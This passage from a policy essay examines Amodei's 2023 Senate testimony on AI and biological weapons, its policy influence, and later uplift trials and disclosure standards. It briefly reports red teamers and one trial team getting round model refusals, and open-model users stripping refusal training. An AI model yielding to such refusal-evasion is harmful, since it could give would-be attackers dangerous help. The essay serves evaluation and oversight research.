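Amodei gave the example of a process that Anthropic was piloting to warn other companies about its biology findings. He acknowledged that it was not mainly meant for the public, but thought it was similar to public disclosure. The two may be similar for preventing harm, since a rival that hears of a weakness can fix its own model, but a report that goes only to competitors gives legislators no way to check a claim. Amodei supported a legal requirement and said that much of the necessary process was missing. Blumenthal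 did not ask whether Congress or a government agency could see the reports that Anthropic was already preparing for other companies, and the conversation moved on to product recalls.

The subcommittee could still have asked about the claim after the hearing. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks for written questions and said that he might have some himself. Besides the opening statements and testimony, the contents of the printed volume list only a Wall Street Journal article on Kenyan workers that Hawley had submitted. Neither the contents nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing lists any questions for the record. There were probably none, because the volume for the same subcommittee's next hearing, on 12 September, lists responses to written questions from all three witnesses. A senator may still have written to Anthropic privately or accepted Amodei's offer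 of a briefing, but any answer would not have been public.

### From the hearing into policy

Many people have since repeated the claim that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, so a later proposal may not stem from Amodei's testimony. Citations of the testimony are easy to check, but showing that it influenced a proposal requires some reason to think the proposal would have been different if Amodei had not testified.

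In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley released their own one-page plan, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, through Blumenthal's office. It calls for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Licence holders would have to test models before deployment and report adverse incidents. The plan does not mention biology, weapons or Anthropic.

The main idea did not come from Amodei either. In his opening remarks on 25 July, before any witness spoke, Blumenthal listed licensing, third-party testing and data access for researchers as points on which he was already building agreement. In June, the director of CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, had suggested to a House committee that a new agency might be needed "to license AI software". At the September hearing Blumenthal said he could tie the framework's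 proposals to comments by "Sam Altman or others who have testified", naming the head of OpenAI but not Amodei. Incident reporting is the proposal most likely to have come from the July hearing, where Blumenthal discussed it with the witnesses, but he had raised the subject himself.

In September, Ossoff and Smith both raised the biological danger through hypothetical cases, without mentioning Anthropic's study. Ossoff, who had attended the July hearing, asked how anyone could police a model that gave "a relatively unsophisticated actor" the means of mass destruction once it was small enough to carry around. Smith imagined an academic's modest open model that could help create the next pandemic virus.

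President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, to produce guidance on evaluating biological and cyber harms from AI, and the Department of Energy to develop tools for judging whether a model's output could lead to biological, chemical or nuclear threats. Developers of the largest models had to report to the Department of Commerce. The resemblance to what Amodei wanted is close, but the order's authors did not need the hearing to learn of his concerns. Anthropic had already briefed government officials, and it was among the companies that had made voluntary commitments on testing at the White House four days before he testified. The order's text does not credit the testimony. Influence through those earlier contacts is plausible, and the public record can neither confirm nor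 exclude it. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King made the proposal closest to Amodei's warning. Their letter and framework, published by the Office of Sen. Jack Reed (2024), deal only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The rules would apply to future models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would notify an oversight body before training and would need a licence before release. The body could restrict riskier models to vetted customers or limited public use.

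None of the four senators' 28 footnotes refers to the July 2023 testimony. The senators cite other hearings, including those at which Jeff Alstott of RAND and Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory testified. They also cite Casagrande's statement to Schumer about his firm's work for Anthropic, so they drew indirectly on the company's study. That statement was a better source than Amodei's testimony because Casagrande described the method and admitted its main weakness. He also described an early experiment in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with a language model did significantly better on the operational side than teams with only the internet, but not on the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were so few teams.

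The senators left out that result and the admission that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison. They wrote that Casagrande's firm and others had found that some models "could produce outputs that could assist" in making such weapons, which is accurate but doesn't indicate how much the outputs could help. But they added that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online, and that the danger lay in gathering it into one tool that non-experts could use. Amodei had emphasised knowledge that nobody could find on Google, so the four senators' version is more cautious than his and easier to defend.

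Very little of this became law. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) quoted Romney as saying that June that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict the most serious dangers. According to the same article, a recent bipartisan Senate report had "largely sidestepped the matter". *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, announced a bill based on the framework that would have created a review office in the Department of Commerce. The bill was introduced in December 2024 and did not pass.

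That same month a bipartisan House task force published its report on AI. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger rules, welcomed much of it but complained that its 273 pages used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. The group thought the members had implicitly assumed that AI would never be able to teach terrorists or rogue states to build such weapons. If so, the task force had concluded nearly the opposite of what Blumenthal did, and it is hard to argue that Amodei's warning had persuaded Congress as a whole.

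In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the bill would make developers of advanced systems submit them for weaponization testing before deployment, and would have the Department of Energy generate empirical data to guide regulation. The senators were now asking for the sort of evidence they had not requested from Anthropic in 2023.

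### Credulous, or reasonably cautious?

Someone who thinks the senators were credulous can cite Blumenthal's opening remarks, in which he presented a company's forecast about its own technology as an objective fact and shortened its timeframe. The subcommittee heard from no biologist, asked for no numbers and apparently sent no written questions. It had only a summary of the study, and its chairman assumed that the study was good when he asked his one question about method.

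The more favourable reading is that Amodei's claim was credible because it went against his own interests. He ran a company that sold AI models, yet he told senators that models like his might soon help people commit mass murder. He asked them to forbid the release of new models that had not passed strict tests, including tests by government experts. American courts allow some second-hand evidence for a similar reason, since people don't usually say things that damage their own finances or expose them to prosecution unless they believe them.

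Strict rules can also protect the companies that already dominate a market, because much of the cost of testing and licensing is the same for small and large firms. Anthropic already had a testing programme, so it would have been better prepared than most newcomers. Amodei also wanted the subcommittee to challenge advocates of open models to show that they could keep safeguards in place after release, and free models compete with the ones Anthropic sells. A frightening claim about what a product can do can also advertise it.

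Legislators and witnesses knew of this objection. Blumenthal said in July that industries often capture the agencies that regulate them, and the framework he wrote with Hawley includes strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. In September Smith, whose company was among the largest in the field, supported licensing but warned against making a licence so hard to get that "only a small number of big companies can get it". William Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to deploy models without huge barriers. This would also have benefited NVIDIA, which sells chips to all of them. Romney's group wrote that new requirements must not "bar new entrants". Their computing threshold largely achieves this, since a developer who can afford to train such a model can probably afford to have it tested. It does less for developers of open models,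 who could lose the right to release their work freely.

The argument about incumbents is only partly convincing as an explanation of Amodei's testimony. In 2023 Anthropic was much smaller than Google, Microsoft or Meta, and the rules he proposed would have bound it as tightly as those companies. He told senators that open models released so far carried relatively limited risks, that there was room for small and medium-sized open models, and that he was concerned about large companies spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. His proposed rules might have shielded Anthropic from some competitors, but they would also have given the government a veto over Anthropic's products.

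Even if Amodei's motives were entirely good, that would be evidence only that he believed what he said. People who warn against their own interest can misread an experiment or extrapolate too far, and a self-interested warning can be correct. The senators could not have settled whether the biological claim was correct by studying his motives. Hawley's questions about Google were useful for other purposes, but they did not test that claim.

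Blumenthal accepted the date too readily. His support for independent testing is easier to defend, because he would have had good reason to want it even if the danger had been ten years away, and it would have produced evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's word. Amodei told the subcommittee that any regulation would be "a rubber stamp" without reliable measurement. It is often sensible to act on a plausible warning before the proof is complete, but the senators could still have asked how many questions the experts had put to the models, how often the models answered correctly, and how well the experts would have done with a search engine. Answering would not have required anyone to reveal information about pathogens.

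## Whether the 2023 forecast came true

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended on 25 July 2026. He had warned that models in 2023 could already give some useful help with the hard steps in making a biological weapon, and that this help would grow. He saw a substantial risk that models could supply every missing piece by 2025 or 2026. If they did, he said, many more people would be able to carry out a large attack.

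The third statement was about a risk, so no single outcome can refute it, just as a dry day does not refute a 50 per cent forecast of rain. Later evidence can still show whether what he warned of happened.

### Useful help in 2023

In January 2024, six months after the hearing, two organisations published trials of models from 2023. The first was RAND, and Amodei had cited its president in his written testimony. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial in which 12 teams of three researchers each played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios. Each researcher had up to 80 hours over seven weeks to help write an attack plan. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and a language model. Eight experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

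The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The two models in the RAND study still had their safeguards, and one refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google. Anthropic's experts had learned to get round refusals, so the RAND result does not contradict theirs. The team's skills also made more difference than the model did. Mouton and colleagues added a team skilled at getting round refusals, and it wrote the highest-scoring plan. However, fewer experts scored that plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other scores. The researchers attributed the team's success in biology mainly to careful reading of published papers.

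OpenAI ran a larger, shorter trial, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company gave five written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, which had done Anthropic's red teaming, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions.

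On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, only a very large gain would have been. Participants had five hours at most and GPT-4 could not browse the web, so the trial may have understated how much GPT-4 could help a patient attacker. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the limitations of both trials were serious enough that policymakers should treat the trials as a guide to further research.

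Casagrande's account of Gryphon's tests supports Amodei's first statement, that models could fill in some steps but not reliably, and neither trial conflicts with it. But nobody showed that models in 2023 helped people noticeably more than a search engine did, and Anthropic itself had called the effect "small".

### Growth after 2023

Models' knowledge of biology grew quickly, as Amodei expected. One measure is the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Claude went from scoring below world-class virologists to comfortably above them within a year. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its newest model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a score of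 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. The previous Mythos model had scored 0.59, so the test no longer shows much progress.

It is harder to say how much more these models help people, because nobody has published the same trial on successive models from 2023 to 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic described small experiments in which its employees and outside contractors planned, on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon. The groups with Claude seemed to do better than the groups with only the internet, but even the best plan written with Claude's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

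Anthropic then ran a similar trial on Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies and credited Anthropic with one such trial and the others with none. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial.

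When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. Anthropic explained that because results on its tests were improving, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. The company had not established that the model gave that much help, and tests with groups of eight to ten people could hardly have settled the question.

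So the second statement came true for what models know and probably for how much they help, although it is uncertain how much more they help.

### Every missing piece

The best public test of the third statement ran from June to August 2025, almost exactly two years after the hearing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with very little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a kind of virus not known to cause disease. They received no protocols or training on the equipment.

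A random draw determined which participants had only the internet and which also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models made no visible difference to the main result, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

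The group with models had better partial results. In that group, 69 per cent of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

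The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, which made it hard to choose a convenient result afterwards.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), also writing for RAND, argued from examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Such examples are good evidence that a model has the knowledge, but weaker evidence that a novice could act on it, which is what Hong and colleagues tried to measure.

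The laboratory trial covers only the start of Amodei's window. The most relevant public evidence for the end of it comes from Anthropic, which wrote in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is a serious warning, but it concerns people who already have money and staff, while Amodei warned about the much larger number of people who lack expertise.

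In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use a known weapon, while CB-2 covers help with new ones. In the card's summary, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". In the body, it wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively" treated earlier models as if they did. After presenting its test results, it concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold. A legislator who read only the summary would get a firmer finding than the evidence supports, as happened with Amodei's opening remarks in 2023.

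Anthropic also asked outside specialists to try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet rated a Claude model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

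The next model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026, after the window had closed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card on an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have led it to conclude otherwise.

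Whether models could "fill in all" the missing steps by July 2026 depends on how reliable they had to be. If an occasional correct answer to each question is enough, Gryphon had found that models could nearly do this in 2023, so the forecast was close to true when Amodei made it. If the answers must be good enough for a novice to rely on from start to finish, the evidence from 2025 counts against the forecast, and Anthropic's 2026 tests do not show that models had become that reliable. The stricter reading is the one that would worry a senator, and the third statement has not been shown to be true on that reading.

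### Why the tests disagree

A model that beats virologists on a test does not necessarily help novices in a laboratory. In the test, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out whatever is irrelevant. A novice has to do all of that before asking the model anything, and then has to recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that their participants could get good instructions for growing cells, but that the models often gave incorrect answers on a task involving DNA sequences. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

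Many studies of novices involve no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on tasks from eight benchmarks, all on a computer.

Written plans are closer to the real problem, but graders can only mark what people write down. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant detail. It could not tell whether they had found more information or only written more of it down, since someone using a search engine may leave out a detail that a model includes automatically. Written plans also don't test whether people can handle contaminated samples or broken equipment.

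Laboratory work also requires manual skill and patience. Both groups in the 2025 trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the participants who had access to models also became less convinced that the models were helping them.

But a laboratory trial can also understate the danger. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Newer models and better-trained users might do considerably better, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, the trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

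More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells to the required standard, far more than the researchers had expected of a skill that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. If some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up than experts believed, the need for it protects the public less than Amodei thought in 2023, and a model also adds less to what people can learn without it.

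### More people able to attack

The fourth statement is the hardest to score because biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one would tell us very little. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 attacks of all kinds over about 50 years, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. The number of people capable of a large attack could double without changing those figures for a long time.

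Attempts to misuse models might give an earlier sign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five case studies in biology, all involving researchers whose work could have both peaceful and harmful uses. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) describes one of them, a request for help with a grant application for research into making a virus more harmful.

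Researchers who write grant applications are not the amateurs Amodei had in mind. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant any harm, and it banned them because they had combined sensitive work with attempts to hide it. The cases show that people with scientific training want this kind of help and that Anthropic can detect some of them, but not that anyone gained the ability to carry out an attack.

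The larger difficulty is that Amodei's written statement said the risk would arise if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place, and Anthropic did put them in place. When it launched Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. The November models follow the same pattern, with safeguards on the public version and access to the other by application, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

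A company that annoys paying customers with these safeguards probably believes its own warnings. But the safeguards also mean that we cannot tell from later events whether the original claim was right. Even after an attack, investigators would have to establish that it depended on a model's help, and whether that model had safeguards.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing models with the safeguards off, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory and Anthropic does before each release. That is the right way to test the third statement, but it doesn't settle the fourth, because nobody can run a trial with real attackers. The condition may also hold for Anthropic's models but not for open ones, whose users can remove the training that makes the models refuse harmful requests.

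Safeguards also reduce the incentive to measure what models can do. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that once it has the necessary protections in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible when deciding whether to release a product, because the company would apply the same protections either way. But Anthropic now assumes its models can significantly help people with basic training, which is the threshold closest to what Amodei told the Senate, so it has less reason each year to find out whether he was right.

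The public evidence doesn't settle whether the fourth statement is true, because no trial has yet measured how much obstacles other than lack of knowledge would still hold people back.

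## What Anthropic could have disclosed in 2023

Some doubt about Amodei's forecast was unavoidable, because nobody in July 2023 could test a model that did not yet exist. But Anthropic had already tested existing models, and an outsider could have checked its account of those tests with perhaps two pages of ordinary information, most of which would not have helped an attacker.

Companies had no agreed format for such pages at the time. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, later drew up 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Comparing a 2023 statement with these criteria is fair because medicine and the social sciences had adopted similar reporting rules years earlier. The criteria cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with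 a marking scheme, but not open-ended red teaming. Anthropic had done both, as it had developed "quantitative evaluations" alongside its red teaming.

### The questions and the marking

Amodei told senators that models filled in some of the harder steps "incompletely and unreliably". Both words could have been numbers.

To replace words like "unreliably" with numbers, Anthropic would have had to say how many questions it asked and how often it repeated each one. The method Casagrande described for Gryphon would have produced at least several hundred answers, though he did not say how many came from Claude. If the models answered a question correctly in two tries out of ten, "unreliably" would mean 20 per cent. Publishing the counts would have carried no risk. Breaking the results down by stage of weapons production would have carried a small risk, because it shows an attacker where a model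 is most useful, but OpenAI published such a breakdown in its 2024 trial.

The type of question matters as much as the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two ways of scoring OpenAI's models on the same virology test. When the models had to pick one correct answer from a list, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. When they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. A reader who saw only the results of the easier version would have seen no improvement in the newer model.

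An example question would help an outside biologist judge whether the test measured recall of facts or the harder skill of working out why an experiment failed. A company can safely publish one by blacking out the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues give a model example that omits the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the structure of the question and the approximate length of the answer. Anthropic was still not publishing an example question in May 2025. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues complained that readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or planning.

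The marking scheme is more dangerous to publish because a detailed one lists the correct steps and is close to a recipe. OpenAI had good reason to withhold its own. But a company can publish the scale without the answers. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) published in full the scales that experts used to rate a model's answers to questions about bacterial weapons. On the completeness scale, a 6 means that an answer has most of the relevant steps but lacks several, an 8 means that it has all the essential ones, and a 10 means that someone could carry out the task from it.

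A scale like that would have given "incompletely" a definite meaning. It also shows how much the result depends on the pass mark. In Ackerman and colleagues' trial, 42 per cent of answers scored at least 6 for completeness, but only 13 per cent scored at least 8. A witness could truthfully say that the same model filled in nearly half of the steps or about an eighth of them.

Anthropic could also have disclosed how often the graders agreed, which would have given an attacker no useful information. Suppose two biologists each mark 80 per cent of a model's answers as correct, and they give the same mark 80 per cent of the time. Two people assigning marks at random in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time. The biologists have therefore covered only 12 of the 32 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, a score of about 0.38 on a common measure called Cohen's kappa.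 Such a low score would suggest that the rubric was vague or that experts differ about what counts as dangerous help.

Naming the experts would have done less to expose an error, but it would have shown outsiders whom to ask. In a 2023 response to the British government, Anthropic named two outside groups that had evaluated its models, the Alignment Research Center and a Stanford benchmarking project. It described the group that examined national security misuse only as "a third party". People who know how to make biological weapons may not want strangers to know it, which is a reason to protect individuals. The firm's name was much less sensitive, and OpenAI named Gryphon as its own contractor in January 2024. Anthropic could have disclosed the firm's name, the number of experts, their qualifications, whether it paid them, and whether they could disagree publicly.

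### Scores by model size

The forecast was based on the idea that bigger models do better, but Anthropic reported only "indications" of this. It could have published a short table with the name or version of each model, its size relative to the others, the mitigations in place and the share of correct answers. Exact sizes are a trade secret, but relative sizes would have been enough, and competitors would have learned little from them beyond what they could already guess.

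Readers could then have tried the extrapolation themselves. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that Anthropic had tested three models, each with four times the effective computing power of the one before (chips, speed and algorithms combined). The smallest gave one right answer for every 16 wrong, the next one for every 8, and the largest one for every 4, or about 6, 11 and 20 per cent correct. The ratio of right to wrong answers doubles with each fourfold increase in computing power.

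If the pattern continued, a model that was right 90 per cent of the time would need a ratio 36 times better than the largest model's, and therefore about 1,300 times the computing power (36 squared). At the growth rates in Amodei's written testimony, roughly six- to twentyfold a year, that would take about two and a half to four years. Getting to 99 per cent would take four to nearly seven. With these invented scores, the forecast of two to three years would be plausible for 90 per cent reliability but too early for 99 per cent.

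The table would also have exposed weaknesses in the data. Results from two models cannot show whether a trend is speeding up or slowing down. An average score can rise while scores on the hardest questions stay at zero, which would matter a great deal to a claim about "all the missing pieces". Anthropic could have reported how many questions no model had ever answered correctly without identifying them.

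### The baseline, and how many attempts it needs

Anthropic needed a comparison group to show that its model helped people more than the internet did, a claim it made in its post the day after the hearing, but not to show that the model could answer some hard questions. The easiest version would have been to give the same several dozen questions to biologists with a search engine and grade their answers the same way. A proper uplift study would randomly assign people without expertise to two groups.

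The size of each group depends on how large an effect the company wants to be able to detect. A standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of attempts in each group, p₁ is the success rate with only the internet, and p₂ is the rate with the internet and a model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in 20 when the model makes no difference (the 5 per cent level). The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80 per cent power).

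These figures are illustrative and are not Anthropic's. Suppose that people with only the internet complete a task 20 per cent of the time, and the company wants to know whether a model raises this to 35 per cent. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 135 attempts per group. The study needs only about 36 attempts per group if the model raises the rate to 50 per cent, but about 1,090 if the model raises it to 25 per cent.

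The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but they are not if each person makes several. Fifteen people attempting nine tasks each would make 135 attempts, but someone who is good at one task is probably good at the others. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the study would need about 2.6 times as many attempts, or roughly 350 per group.

Anthropic's figure of more than 150 hours with experts doesn't show whether there were enough attempts for either the 135-attempt or the 36-attempt case, because the formula requires a count of attempts. In OpenAI's trial, each task took about 20 to 30 minutes. At half an hour each, two groups of 135 attempts would take 135 hours, which would just fit within 150. At four hours each, they would take 1,080 hours, and even two groups of 36 would take 288. Anthropic did not report that anyone had worked on the same questions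 without the model.

Adding a baseline can make a model look either more or less dangerous. When Google published its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

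Publishing a baseline carries some risk, since an attacker could infer from a high score for the internet group that the information is online. OpenAI judged this risk acceptable. It reported that finding papers with step-by-step protocols, even for quite dangerous agents, "was not as difficult as we anticipated", but did not name the papers.

### A forecast that could fail

Amodei gave a period of two to three years, but he did not say how to tell when AI systems could "fill in all the missing pieces". He could have written, for example: "We think there is a 50 per cent chance that, by 25 July 2026, at least one model, tested without mitigations, will answer every question in a sealed file correctly at least nine times out of ten. Three biologists who do not work for us will mark the answers."

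That version would have revealed nothing hazardous as long as the questions stayed sealed. It would also have settled in advance whether an occasional right answer was enough, a point on which interpretations of the forecast still differ. If the company wanted to make a claim about novices instead, it could have specified success rates for people with and without the model.

The company would also have needed to make interim predictions, such as the scores of its next two models. If both models had scored far below the predictions, senators would have learned by 2024 or 2025 that progress was slower than extrapolated. McCaslin and colleagues recommend predictions of this kind for the three to six months after a release, along with an estimate of when a later model might reach a dangerous threshold. They also want companies to say which results would have changed their conclusion, and to register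 those conditions with the public or a credible outside body before running the tests.

### What critics said at the time

Several people made the main objections within months of the hearing. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn proposed a "principle of substitution", under which a case for restricting models must show that they provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere. The essay examines every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. That paper recommends that developers not openly release a model if it poses significant threats, such as material help with biological weapons, that outweigh the benefits.

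1a3orn ranked Anthropic's statements as the best evidence cited. Much of the rest traced back to a single exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. No group tried to find the same information with a search engine. Without that comparison, the exercise would produce worrying answers even if Google gave the same ones, so it could not have shown that open models were safe. 1a3orn allowed that Anthropic's study might have been able to show this, but only because nobody outside the company knew how it worked.

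A researcher at SecureBio who had worked on a follow-up to that exercise agreed with the criticism in the comments, saying that a search-engine comparison would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had considered one beforehand and decided against it. On 2 November 2023, freedomandutility (2023) shared the essay on another forum in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* and asked for better-designed experiments from groups such as the British and American AI safety institutes.

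Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024). They proposed judging openly released models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so they had an interest in the question. But their test does not favour either side, and they encourage more research, which might find a larger risk.

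*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a paper from a meeting at Columbia, briefly summarises a six-part framework for analysing risk. A complete analysis identifies the threat, the risk that exists without the models, the existing defences, the evidence of extra risk, the difficulty of defending against it, and the uncertainties. In his written testimony, Amodei identified the threat and described some new safeguards. He asserted that some of the knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks, but offered no evidence that anyone had looked. He did not discuss existing defences against biological attack, and he gave no range of uncertainty beyond the word "substantial".

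When OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, published its trial in January 2024, it cited Anthropic's statements among the evidence that models can produce dangerous biological information. It added that nobody had made clear whether models made such information easier to get than existing resources did.

### The case for saying less

A public explanation of why a weapon is easier to make than people think could help someone make it, which is a serious argument for secrecy in this field. The SecureBio employee who defended withholding evidence in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* also wrote that laws based on private information are not unusual in security, and gave nuclear secrets and spying as examples. Another commenter replied that governments can also invent secret evidence, and cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

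The nuclear comparison only partly helps Anthropic. Officials who rely on secret intelligence usually have colleagues and overseers with the clearance to read it, whereas a company that keeps its test results secret may have no one outside who can demand to see them. The argument that disclosure would be hazardous also does not explain why the company withheld the number of questions.

Urgency is a better excuse for the missing baseline. If the danger was two years away, waiting a year for a careful trial would have used half the time left to prepare. OpenAI's trial came out six months after the hearing, and laboratory trials take longer. Some commenters on the essay argued that governments must act under uncertainty and that temporary rules were justified while researchers gathered better evidence. 1a3orn replied that most rules are not temporary and that regulators rarely loosen them.

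Anthropic could reasonably have warned senators on 25 July without a baseline, provided it told them that it had none. Amodei could have said this in one sentence of his testimony, with no extra preparation. Anthropic came close the next day, when it listed the comparison with a search engine as future work. One commenter thought that the lack of a control group was a smaller fault in such studies than the failure to list it as a limitation.

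Strict demands for disclosure might also discourage early warnings. Amodei volunteered his finding. If companies had to hand over their files only when they spoke up, a cautious lawyer would advise them to say nothing, and Congress would hear less about dangers that only the companies can see. This is a strong reason not to treat every incomplete warning as a scandal.

The risk of discouraging candour is a weaker reason to accept the same evidence for every purpose. If a company asks senators to watch a problem, an honest account of what it saw may be enough. But Amodei wanted a law that would have affected many people who had no access to his data, and members can fairly request more evidence when a witness wants Congress to do more. A legal duty to disclose would also remove the disadvantage to companies that speak candidly if it applied to every large developer, including those that had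 never testified.

### Releasing the evidence in layers
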